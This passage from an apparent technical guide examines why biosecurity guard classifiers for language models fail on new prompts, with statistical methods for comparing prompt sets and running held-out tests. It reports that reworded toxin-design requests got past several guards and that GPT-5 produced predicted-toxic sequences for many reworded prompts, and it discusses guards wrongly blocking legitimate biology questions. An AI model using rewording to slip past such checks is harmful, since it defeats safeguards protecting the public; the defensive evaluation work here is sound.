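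If blocking explains the whole fall in Gemini's score, BERT-large blocked about 41% of the questions that Gemini would otherwise have answered correctly (38.5 of 94.0 percentage points). The same calculation gives 41% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose score fell from 82.4% to 48.5%, and 56% for Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 46.7% to 20.6%. The guard blocks the same questions for every model, so the higher share for Llama suggests that the guard mostly blocked easy questions. Gemini got only 6% of the questions wrong without the guard, so the guard blocked between 38.5% and 44.5% of all questions. Llama would then have answered roughly 59–68% of the blocked questions correctly, but only 33–37% of the rest.

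The paper's tables give different rates of benign blocking because the classifiers were tested on different prompts. The rates above, 1.0% for BioSafe-Guard and 0.7% for BERT-large, come from 300 separate prompts and are the better guide. Another table gives 0.3% and 2.0%, measured on held-out portions of the 600 training prompts. BioSafe-Guard therefore blocks more benign prompts than BERT-large in the first test and fewer in the second, but the differences are only one prompt and five prompts.

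ShieldGemma's detection rate is also reported as 50.9%, measured with a general policy on dangerous content. The full system used a policy specific to biology, and its refusal rate was 25–28%, depending on the main model. ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of its input, and changing the policy seems to have halved its recall. Llama Guard 3 refused 84–85% in both kinds of test.

### What a single template leaves out

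SPIKE-Bench avoids a common mistake by using the same template for toxic and benign prompts, so a prompt's layout does not reveal its label. But the classifiers were trained only on requests to design a protein, and nothing in that data determines how they should score an exam question about photosynthesis. BERT-large and BioSafe-Guard both fitted the training prompts almost perfectly, yet BERT-large classified many such questions as harmful, while BioSafe-Guard classified nearly all of them as legitimate.

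A classifier trained on prompts from one template typically scores very well on new prompts from that template but fails on others. It can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. The model card, *BioSafe-Guard*, lists as limitations that all the training prompts came from one template and that the classifier did not learn to handle other languages, roleplay or conversations over several turns.

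BERT-large left the XSTest refusal rate unchanged for all three main models, so a general reaction to alarming words does not explain its mistakes. It may have reacted to biology as a subject or to the layout of exam questions. The published tests cannot separate these, because the only ordinary biology in them comes from a multiple-choice exam. Running BERT-large on MMLU-Pro's history or law questions would help show which it was.

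Quan and colleagues conclude that biomedical pre-training is critical for avoiding such mistakes. That is plausible, since a model that has learned from biomedical papers has more relevant knowledge for distinguishing venom peptides from ordinary cell biology. The comparison is also fair with respect to the classifier's size and training prompts.

However, the conclusion rests on very few comparisons. The paper reports one deployed classifier of each kind and lists a single random seed. With only 600 training prompts, a second BERT-large trained from another seed might treat exam questions quite differently. The drops with the three main models are not independent confirmations, because the same guard blocked the same questions each time. BioLinkBERT's pre-training also used links between documents, so it differs from BERT in more than the subject of its training text.

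A test on reworded requests gives some further support. The team rewrote 50 of the benchmark's prompts in four ways, and BioSafe-Guard flagged 96%, 96%, 92% and 80% of the four sets of rewrites, compared with 98.9% of the original benchmark. The paper reports the 92% in its main text but the 80% only in an appendix. With 50 prompts, an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 89%.

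On the same four versions, BERT-base, which has no biomedical pre-training, flagged 98%, 96%, 82% and 54% of the prompts. The 26-point gap between it and BioSafe-Guard on the last version is too large to be chance. But BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, differs from BioSafe-Guard in size as well as pre-training. Size made almost no difference on the original prompts, where BERT-base flagged 97.8% and BERT-large 97.5%, though it could matter more on unfamiliar ones. The test also had no reworded legitimate requests, so a guard that flagged every unfamiliar biology request would have scored 100%.

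Biomedical pre-training probably helped, but comparing one pair of classifiers can't show how much. Training each classifier several times and scoring every run on the same exam and the same reworded prompts would give a much firmer answer.

### Harmful and legitimate prompts from different sources

Many prompt sets have only one label. After two closely related datasets are merged, Fomin's collection has six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless ones, and six with both. A classifier can predict the label in a one-label dataset from any feature that identifies the dataset. For example, if all the emails in the collection are harmless, it can learn to label emails as harmless.

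Such identification is easy. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. To find out how much the attack detector depended on such information, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally matching one concept. The detector gives each feature j a weight, w_j. Fomin retrained it with each dataset i left out in turn and calculated how much of the weight remained in the worst case:

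r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j^(−i) is the weight without dataset i. A value near 1 means the feature predicts attacks whichever datasets are present. A value near 0 means the feature was useful only because of one dataset, and a negative value means its weight changed sign without that dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the language model. Some only identified a dataset, for example by its email formatting. Others occurred in several datasets but predicted attacks only because of how Fomin had combined those datasets.

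A developer could easily recreate this problem in biology. The pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark had no legitimate prompts. If the developer added legitimate questions to it from a student forum, a guard could learn to recognise forum posts. Including both labels in each dataset reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fomin still found a large gap between familiar and unseen datasets when counting only datasets with both labels.

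In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven language models, using harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they flagged only 0–43% of prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful sets they had not seen. They also wrongly flagged 5–21% of Dolly, an unseen set of harmless requests.

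In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A likely explanation is that the probe learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so such a probe would miss most of AdvBench, like the guard in the example at the start of this section.

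### Wording and meaning

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what their probes had learned. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short runs of words. Its accuracy on prompts from familiar sources was 84–100%, and mostly above 95%. Word counts are therefore enough to do well on the usual test, although this does not prove that the probes relied on them.

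In a second, more direct control, the team had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each harmful prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes had flagged nearly all the originals, and they still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased those harmless versions without changing their meaning, the false alarm rate fell to 0–17%. Both sets were harmless, so the change in phrasing must account for most of the difference.

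These results show that familiar phrasing alone can trigger a probe. The dangerous content also made some difference, since the probes flagged fewer of the harmless versions than of the originals. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacement words that sounded or looked like the originals, which probably produced some strange sentences, and a probe might flag these partly because they are strange.

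The fault appeared in more than one type of probe. Three kinds of classifier did badly on the harmless versions, and probes trained on the first, middle or last layer of a model did badly on AdvBench. Even probes trained on the first layer, where a model has done little processing, were 94–98% accurate on familiar sources.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on all four datasets tested, including HarmBench and AdvBench. They could evidently distinguish harmful from harmless requests here, but the probes had not learned to use that information. The models might do less well on borderline biology, because all four datasets are public and differ sharply from one another.

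In biology, names are an especially easy shortcut for a classifier. A dangerous organism's name will appear in many harmful prompts and, unless the makers of the prompt set take care, in few legitimate ones. A guard trained on such a set can learn to flag the name, as some open guards do with the names of diseases. Its false alarms then cluster among people with ordinary reasons to use the name. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with trigger words when their probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

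A guard could classify nearly all of SPIKE-Bench's benign prompts correctly by looking only for venom-related words, so these prompts are a weak test of whether it relies on that shortcut. Quan and colleagues excluded proteins with toxin-related annotations and checked the finished prompts for references to toxins, virulence factors and pathogens. The largest groups that remained were ordinary cell proteins, such as those that switch other proteins on or build new ones.

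The check seems to have missed a few cases, which BioSafe-Guard misclassified. Its three false alarms concern one protein from tick saliva and two from disease-causing bacteria, *Clostridium perfringens* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. All three proteins have medical or research uses. The set would need many more such prompts to show how often the guard flags a protein as dangerous because of where it comes from. The published false-alarm rate of 1.0% is weak evidence of how often the guard would wrongly flag requests from a laboratory that works on these bacteria every day.

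Dependence on wording also makes guard models miss harmful requests. ShieldGemma flagged none of the toxin-design requests in any of the four reworded versions. Llama Guard 3 flagged between 0% and 52%, depending on the version, down from 84.5% on the original benchmark, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged at most 4%, down from 52%. The underlying task was the same, so these guards must have depended heavily on how the original prompts described it.

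Safety training in the main model can have the same weakness. GPT-5 produced a plausible sequence predicted to be toxic for 2% of the 50 original prompts and for 40–52% of the reworded ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced no such sequences for any version of the prompts.

### Missing topics and conflicting labels

SPIKE-Bench covers only protein toxins. About three-quarters of its prompts concern toxins that act on nerves, ion channels or related receptors, and the rest mostly concern toxins that damage cells or disturb blood clotting. The classifiers' training prompts also covered only protein design, so they included no requests about growing viruses, for example. BioSafe-Guard's published tests contain no harmful biology outside toxin design, so they don't show whether it would flag such a request, and its 98.9% is not a detection rate for biological misuse in general.

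When a topic is missing from the training set, recall is typically high on most themes and close to zero on one or two, but a test set with the same gap will not reveal this. BioTIER's results for main models, described in the previous section, had this pattern, and SecureBio now plans smaller sets of prompts aimed at the gaps it found. Topics can also be missing from the legitimate training prompts, which leads to false alarms. This may be why BERT-large blocked exam questions, since its legitimate training prompts contained no general biology.

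Adding prompts from other benchmarks widens coverage but can bring in the contradictory labels described in the previous section. Suppose one set has 60 requests labeled harmful and another has 20 similar requests labeled legitimate. If the guard cannot tell the sets apart, standard training pushes its score for such requests towards 60/80, or 0.75, so at a threshold of 0.5 it will flag all of them. If it can tell the sets apart by style, it can fit both sets of labels by learning which set each prompt came from. Contradictory labels make this shortcut more useful in training, and a guard that learns it will label a new request according to which set its phrasing resembles.

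A developer can recognise this problem by reading the errors, which will concentrate on one type of request. Many of them would be correct answers under the other set's rule. The seven SPIKE-Bench prompts that the guard missed partly fit this pattern. UniProt lists all seven proteins as toxins, but each also has an established medical, agricultural or research use. A benchmark that judged requests by their likely purpose might label some of the seven as legitimate, which would make the guard's answers to those prompts correct.

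### A threshold that no longer fits

A uniform change in scores leaves AUC the same but can make the old threshold wrong. This is the easiest failure to repair because a new threshold may be enough. It cannot be the main problem with the probes from Wang and colleagues that flagged more harmless requests than harmful ones. The paper does not give BERT-large's scores on the exam questions, so we cannot tell whether a uniform change is the main problem there.

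BioSafe-Guard uses a threshold of 0.5. On held-out training prompts, only 6 of 600 scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Quan and colleagues conclude that the choice of threshold hardly matters, which is true for prompts from the same template. Scores on other prompts may be distributed quite differently.

Extreme scores can also be wrong. BioSafe-Guard missed seven toxin-design prompts, and five of them scored below 0.02. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the other two, which scored 0.189 and 0.412, but would still miss those five. It is therefore worth checking whether the errors lie close to the threshold before changing it.

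The best threshold also depends on the mix of requests. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested a biology guard at three levels of strictness. They judged the middle level the best balance, with 60% recall, 90% precision and a 6.7% false-positive rate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72 out of 1. The strictest level resisted attacks better but raised more false alarms.

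Those figures imply that about half the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% of requests were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 8% and an F1 of about 0.15. A different level might then have the best F1, even with the same guard and the same kinds of request.

### Inputs in a new form

A guard trained on short typed requests may later receive protein sequences, data files or long conversations, some of which are too long for it to process in full. *BioSafe-Guard* reports that its classifier processes only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of an input. The score for a request with a long sequence file therefore reflects only the beginning. Developers can detect this failure by comparing results for short and long inputs. A longer limit would not be enough to catch hazards that only an analysis of the data would reveal.

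Sequence data also contain shortcuts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that simple statistics such as sequence length or the proportions of the DNA letters are enough to solve some sequence benchmarks. SPIKE-Bench's own toxicity checker, ToxinPred2, has a related weakness because it classifies a protein only by how much of each amino acid it contains, ignoring their order. It recognised 93.2% of the benchmark's known toxins and wrongly flagged only 2.7% of 300 non-toxic proteins. Yet when Quan and colleagues gave it random strings with the same lengths and mix of amino acids as real toxins, it labelled 57% of them toxic. The benchmark's separate plausibility check rejected these strings, so they did not distort the published results, but a developer who screened a model's answers with ToxinPred2 alone would not have that check.

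Language models do poorly at this task for a different reason, which is that judging a sequence requires calculations they were not equipped to do. Quan and colleagues asked five of them whether each of Gemini-3-Flash's 631 answers was a genuine biosecurity threat. The benchmark's software had marked 320 as plausible and toxic. Four of the models each identified at most 4 of these, and the fifth identified 56, with 49 false alarms, although all five could follow the text reasonably well. The comparison is somewhat strict, because the software only predicts toxicity and a small venom peptide may not be what most people would call a biosecurity threat. Still, an output classifier built for ordinary prose would probably have similar trouble with sequences.

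Conversations cause another mismatch, because BioSafe-Guard scores each turn separately. In 90 test conversations where the harmful purpose emerged over four turns, it flagged 51.1% on the first turn and 97.8% by the third. The team did not test legitimate conversations this way. Each extra turn is another chance for a false alarm, so the false-positive rate per conversation could be well above the 1.0% measured on single requests.

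## How to test whether two prompt sets differ

A guard's score on a second prompt set is good evidence of how it will handle new requests only if that set differs from the guard's training set. Developers can check this before running the guard by removing near-duplicates and comparing the prompts' format, length, vocabulary and topic. They can then convert the prompts to numbers, run a statistical test for a difference between the two sets, and repeat it separately for harmful and legitimate prompts.

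### Duplicates and families

Prompts that occur in both sets make the sets look more alike than they are. Duplicates within one set make them look more different, because a classifier trained on one copy can identify the source of the other from memory. Both problems are likely in biology, where benchmark makers reuse each other's questions. *BioShield* (2026) describes a set, BioRisk-5, that takes some of its questions directly from WMDP. When Fomin checked the 18 datasets for overlap, 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these duplicated prompts were harmless.

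A program can easily find exact copies after removing differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation. To find near-duplicates, a developer can rank pairs of prompts by similarity and read the closest ones. Deleting them automatically is risky because matched negatives are near-duplicates by design. For example, keeping only one prompt from each RefusalBench triple would destroy the comparison the set was built for.

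It is safer to keep such prompts together on one side of any split. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this for detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Every paraphrase or disguised version of a prompt goes into the same part of the data as the original. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical requests, records the underlying scenario in each prompt's identifier, so users can group the variants.

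Families also affect the statistics, because the usual tests assume that each prompt is drawn independently. RefusalBench's 141 prompts come from 47 jobs, so they carry less information than 141 unrelated prompts would. *BioFirewall* (2026) builds one test corpus by combining four hazards with a fixed list of templates, and gives no confidence interval because the corpus is not a sample. A significant difference between such a corpus and another set would only confirm that the templates differ.

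### Simple comparisons

The first step is to compare the prompts' formats, because a clear difference there can make further tests unnecessary. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, lists for each dataset whether an example is a standalone prompt or an instruction inside a document, and how many attacks and harmless examples remain after deduplication. A similar list for biology would show that WMDP has four-option questions and BioSecBench-Refusal has tasks with data files, so no formal test is needed to show that the two differ.

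Comparing the full distributions of prompt length is more informative than comparing the averages. If 70% of the prompts in one set have fewer than 50 words, compared with 30% in the other, the cumulative distributions are 40 percentage points apart at 50 words. The largest gap at any length is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which has a standard significance test. To compare vocabulary, a developer can calculate the share of prompts in each set that contain each word, then look at the words whose shares differ most.

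Comparing topics requires a common list of themes, because each maker divides biology differently. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) compares the themes of two biological sets in words. It describes SafeSci-Bio as specialised, with tasks about genes, toxins and pathogens, and SoSBench-Bio as broader and more naturally worded, with terms drawn mainly from infectious and parasitic diseases. Counting the prompts in each theme would show how much the two sets' topics overlap.

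These features also give a baseline for the formal test. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the source of 78% of prompts from length and punctuation alone, and one given the full text reaches 80%. Length and punctuation then probably account for most of the difference between the two sets.

### Turning prompts into numbers

The formal tests require each prompt to be converted into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embedding models produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Fomin found an average similarity of 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different datasets. A classifier could still identify the source dataset of nearly every prompt, so a seemingly small gap in average similarity can hide differences that are easy to detect.

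The choice of embedding determines which differences a test can find. A general embedding model is suitable for describing the sets. To predict a guard's behavior, it makes sense to also use the guard's internal activations or final scores, because a difference that changes neither cannot affect what the guard flags.

### The classifier two-sample test

If two sets come from the same source, no classifier should be able to tell them apart better than by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a formal test with five steps:

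1. Take equally many prompts from each set and label them 0 for set A and 1 for set B. These labels record the source and have nothing to do with harm.
2. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how often guessing would give an accuracy at least that high. This is the p-value, and a value below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, counts as evidence of a difference.

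With n test prompts, the accuracy of guessing has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). Suppose there are 400 test prompts, half from each set, and the classifier identifies the right source for 320 of them, or 80%. The standard error of guessing is √(1/1,600) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The result is 30 points above chance, which gives z = 30/2.5 = 12, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Even 217 correct answers (54%) would have been significant at the 5% level.

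The z-value grows with the number of prompts, so it does not measure how different the sets are. The accuracy is better for that. Some researchers convert it to the proxy A-distance, where the error is the share of wrong guesses:

proxy A-distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error)

With an error of 20%, the A-distance is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. The scale runs from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it makes no mistakes. In the example, the classifier might assign 80% of set A's prompts to A, but only 20% of set B's. The kind of prompt it assigns to A is then 60 percentage points more common in set A than in set B, and the A-distance is twice that gap. A better classifier might find a larger gap, so a low value can mean that the classifier was poor rather than that the sets are similar. The A-distance only rescales the accuracy, but it lets readers compare results with papers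 that use this scale.

The trained classifier can also help explain how the two sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples it classified most confidently and the features it relied on most. If those examples all begin with the same phrase, the developer has found a template.

Accuracy discards some information, because a prompt that the classifier assigns to set B with 51% confidence counts as much as one it assigns with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. With a good classifier, this approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

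### Maximum mean discrepancy

The second common test needs no trained classifier. Gretton and colleagues described maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in full in 2012. It compares the average similarity of prompts within each set with the average similarity across the sets. For prompts x and x′ from set A and y and y′ from set B:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k, called a kernel, measures similarity. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between all the points. This kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.62 within A, 0.60 within B and 0.55 between A and B, then MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close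 to 0.

To test whether an MMD² of 0.12 could easily arise by chance, the developer pools the prompts from both sets, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If 3 of 999 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. If the prompts come in families, each family should stay together when shuffled.

MMD uses every prompt for the comparison, whereas the classifier test sets some aside for training. However, MMD's result depends on the chosen embedding and kernel, and a value such as 0.12 is hard to interpret. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two methods on papers from different subject categories of a machine-learning conference, with 138 to 394 test examples. Their neural-network classifier detected the difference in every run for all five pairs of categories. The full version of MMD detected it in 88–100% of runs, depending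 on the pair, and a faster approximation did so in 24–97%.

Rabanser and colleagues found the opposite for small samples. They altered two image collections, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of one class, and measured how often each method detected the change. The table shows three of the methods.

| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
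| Compare the scores of the existing image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Train a new classifier to name the source | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the two sets on each score that the existing classifier produces. This suits guard developers, who already have a classifier. They should keep the raw scores, because detection at 100 samples fell from 47% to 22% when Rabanser and colleagues used only the final decisions. BioSafe-Guard's scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so rounding them would remove the small differences that contain most of the information.

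The methods may rank differently on text, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a subject for future work. They trained a large image network to predict which set each example came from, and this takes many examples. A simple classifier on top of ready-made text embeddings has much less to learn and should do better with 100 prompts.

### Harmful and legitimate prompts separately

A difference in class balance alone can produce a positive result. About 73% of BioTIER's prompts are harmful under its rule for the public, compared with 43% of BioSecBench-Refusal's tasks. Suppose the harmful prompts in the two sets were indistinguishable from each other, and so were the legitimate ones. On 100 test prompts, half from each set, a classifier that guessed BioTIER for every harmful prompt and BioSecBench-Refusal for every legitimate one would still be right about 65% of the time, which gives z =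 3.

One test should compare the two sets' harmful prompts, and another should compare their legitimate prompts. A difference among the harmful prompts may lower recall, while a difference among the legitimate prompts may raise the false-positive rate. Because two tests give two chances of a false alarm, each should use a significance threshold of 2.5% instead of 5%.

Separating the classes works only if both sets use the same rule for what counts as harmful. If antitoxin design is labeled legitimate in one set and harmful in the other, the split itself will create a difference between the groups. The developer should then relabel the prompts with one rule before separating them.

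### How many prompts it takes

Splitting the sets by class also leaves fewer prompts for each test, and most biological sets are already small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of the classifier test, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and there are n test prompts, the power at the 5% level is approximately:

power = Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

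Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.82 is half of 1.645, the z-value for the 5% limit. The next table applies the formula to two groups of equal size, with half of all prompts kept for testing.

| Prompts per group | Test prompts | Power if true accuracy is 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 14% | 29% | 72% |
| 50 | 50 | 17% | 41% | 90% |
| 150 | 150 | 34% | 79% | Over 99% |
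| 400 | 400 | 64% | 99% | Over 99% |

The first row fits the 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts that Meng and Zhang used. The second is close to RefusalBench's tiers of 47 prompts each and BioSecBench-Refusal's 46 red-team tasks. With groups this small, the test finds only large differences, so a negative result is weak evidence that the sets are alike. The real power is lower still, because a classifier trained on only 50 prompts will usually be less accurate than one trained on plenty. Cross-validation, which tests on each prompt in turn, uses the data better. But the accuracies from its rounds are not independent, so the p-value should come from shuffling the source labels and repeating the whole procedure.

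A difference is even harder to detect when it affects only some of the prompts. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method detected 64% of changes at 100 samples when every image was altered, but only 25% when one image in ten was. A general test could easily miss a new theme that makes up a tenth of a prompt set. Counting prompts by theme is more likely to reveal it.

### Differences that do no harm

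A guard can still work when the test finds a significant difference between two prompt sets. Rabanser and colleagues found such a difference between the official training and test parts of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training part lean slightly to the right. Image classifiers handle this without trouble. In another collection, the training part contained photographs of objects from one range of angles and the test part contained the rest. The statistical test detected the difference easily, but accuracy did not suffer.

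Two prompt sets can be easy to tell apart without the difference having much effect on a guard's accuracy. Fomin's datasets were easy to tell apart, yet for some of them, leaving the dataset out of training barely affected accuracy on it. With enough prompts, almost any two biological sets will differ significantly, if only because different people wrote them. The test is most useful for finding out what the difference is. Whether the difference matters depends on the guard, which can be checked directly by running it on labelled prompts from the new set.

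### Detecting a change in the labelling rule

Both tests compare only the text of the prompts, so they can't detect concept shift. Suppose a developer made two copies of BioTIER, one labelled for the public and one for verified researchers. The middle tier, more than a quarter of the prompts, would have different labels in the two copies. But the text would be identical, so MMD would find no difference and a classifier could only guess which copy a prompt came from.

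To detect concept shift, people have to label the same prompts under both rules. A developer might draw 100 prompts from each set, mix them and hide their sources and original labels. Annotators with the necessary training then label all 200 under rule A and, separately, under rule B. The result might look like this:

| | Harmful under rule B | Legitimate under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under rule A | 70 | 30 |
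| Legitimate under rule A | 6 | 94 |

The rules agree on 164 of the 200 prompts, or 82%. Of the other 36, 30 are harmful only under rule A and 6 only under rule B. If the disagreements were random, there would be about 18 of each. The difference gives z = (30 − 6)/√36 = 4, so rule A is clearly stricter. Reading the 30 prompts will usually show which clause of the policy is responsible.

Some disagreement is ordinary human error, so at least two people should also label the same prompts under the same rule. Shire and Kim did this for 200 prompts that were supposed to be harmless but resembled attacks. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels, agreed with the first about whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.85 because almost all the prompts were benign, and two people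 guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 97% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately on the finer question of whether a prompt was related to security. Borderline biology prompts would probably cause more disagreement than the clear-cut question of whether these prompts were benign.

The new labels also help explain why a guard scores lower on a second set. Suppose a guard is 95% accurate on set A and 75% accurate on set B when each is scored under its own rule, but 90% accurate on set B when its prompts are relabelled under rule A. Then 15 of the 20 points lost come from the change of rule and 5 from the change in prompts. More training data of the same kind might recover the 5 points, but the developer can recover the other 15 only by choosing one rule.

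Relabelling is easy when the rule is mechanical. For example, anyone can apply RefusalBench's lists of organisms and toxins to another set's targets without an expert panel. Relabelling is harder when the labels come from expert consensus, because it may not be possible to tell from the published labels how the experts would judge a new prompt.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a guard's accuracy when a developer has many new prompts but no labels. Each method needs an assumption about what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that without any assumption, a shift can reduce performance by any amount.

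One method estimates a guard's accuracy from its own scores. It assumes that the guard is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often requests are harmful, so 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, a calibrated guard's expected accuracy is the average of s or 1 − s, whichever is larger, where s is the score of each request. Scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60 would give (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60)/3, or about 82%. The method overestimates accuracy when the guard is confidently wrong, which is common on unfamiliar prompts. Five of BioSafe-Guard's misses scored below 0.02, so the method would treat each as more than 98% likely to be correct.

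Another method is to train several versions of the guard from different random seeds and compare their answers. Whenever two versions disagree about a prompt, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 12% of prompts, their average error rate is at least 6%. The true rate can be much higher, because versions that learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes, which don't show up as disagreements.

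Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight old, labelled prompts so that they resemble the new ones. The classifier from the two-sample test supplies the weights. With equally large samples, an old prompt that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.25. The guard's weighted accuracy on the old prompts then estimates its accuracy on the new ones. This fails when the sets barely overlap, because the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted prompts. For example, if none of the old prompts includes a data file, reweighting can't estimate the guard's accuracy on prompts that do.

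Under prior shift, the share of prompts that a guard flags is enough to estimate its accuracy if its recall and false-positive rate are known. Suppose a guard with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 8% of new requests. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, then 0.90h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.08, so h is about 3.5% and the guard's accuracy is about 95%. But the calculation cannot distinguish this case from one with no harmful requests, where the legitimate requests have changed and the false-positive rate has risen to 8%.

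Labelling a few examples is usually more useful than any of these estimates. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the examples that the source classifier most confidently assigns to the new set and measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their image experiments, this approximated the true accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total sample. These examples are the most unusual, so the estimate may be too pessimistic when most of the new data resembles the old. Labelling a random sample as well would correct for that.

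### What is missing for biology

A limited search found no published study that compares biological prompt sets using a classifier test, MMD or relabelling. The closest work is Fomin's analysis of prompt attacks in general and the qualitative comparison of SafeSci-Bio with SoSBench-Bio.

Access may be part of the reason, since a comparison requires the text of both sets. Quan and colleagues release SPIKE-Bench only to verified researchers and review each request, and RefusalBench's 15 explicitly harmful prompts are private. A team with access to SPIKE-Bench and BioTIER could run the tests in an afternoon on an ordinary computer. Relabelling would take longer because it needs biologists who can apply both rules.

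## How to run a held-out test of a guard model

Comparing two prompt sets shows how they differ, but a developer has to run the guard to find out whether the difference affects its performance. In a held-out test, the developer keeps some labelled prompts out of training and tests the guard on them afterwards. The result depends heavily on which prompts the developer keeps out.

### Five ways to hold prompts out

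| What the developer holds out | Shifts the test can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from each set | None | Training and test prompts share a source |
| A whole prompt set | Covariate shift, prior shift and, if its makers used another labelling rule, concept shift | A drop can have several causes |
| A whole topic | Covariate shift in subject matter | Style and labelling rule may stay the same |
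| Everything after a certain date | Covariate and prior shift as they occur in use, and concept shift if the labels follow each period's policy | Needs dated prompts |
| A private set | The same as for a whole prompt set | Outsiders cannot check the labels |

A separate benchmark can be little stricter than a random split if it comes from the same source as the training data. BioSafe-Guard had an F1 of 0.992 in cross-validation and 98.9% recall on SPIKE-Bench, but the second test was not much harder than the first because Quan and colleagues drew the training prompts and the benchmark from the same protein database.

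In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer starts with several prompt sets, D₁ to D_K, and repeats the following for each one:

score_i = performance on D_i of a guard trained on all sets except D_i

Three sets therefore require three rounds of training. Wang and colleagues' probes had a harder test, because all their harmful training prompts came from one set.

A test that leaves out one set can still be too easy if a similar set stays in training. Fomin tested this with AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of plainly harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left out one set at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin left out the whole category. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), the same change only lowered recall from 70.8% to 69.8%.

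A biosecurity developer could do the same with BioTIER's themes. The developer should leave both the legitimate and the harmful prompts on a theme out of training, because a guard that saw only the legitimate ones could learn that the theme is safe. The 17 top-tier themes have about 15 prompts each, so the results will be imprecise. If a guard flags 12 of 15, its true recall on that theme could be from about 55% to 93%.

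Testing on later prompts comes closest to what happens after deployment. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A random split would have hidden this rise by putting early and late jailbreaks in both the training and test sets. The dates are partly simulated, because the team drew many of the jailbreaks from a website's archive according to how many votes each had at the time. They also assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes, so their test excludes concept shift.

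The guard's builders never see a private test set, so they can't train on it or read its prompts to find out what went wrong. Keeping the set private does not make its prompts differ more from the training data. If the builders receive a score after every change, they can still tune the guard to the set by keeping the changes that raise the score. The set's owner should therefore run it rarely, ideally once per finished guard.

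### Running the test

1. Choose the sets and apply one labelling rule to all of them. If that is impossible, record where the rules differ.
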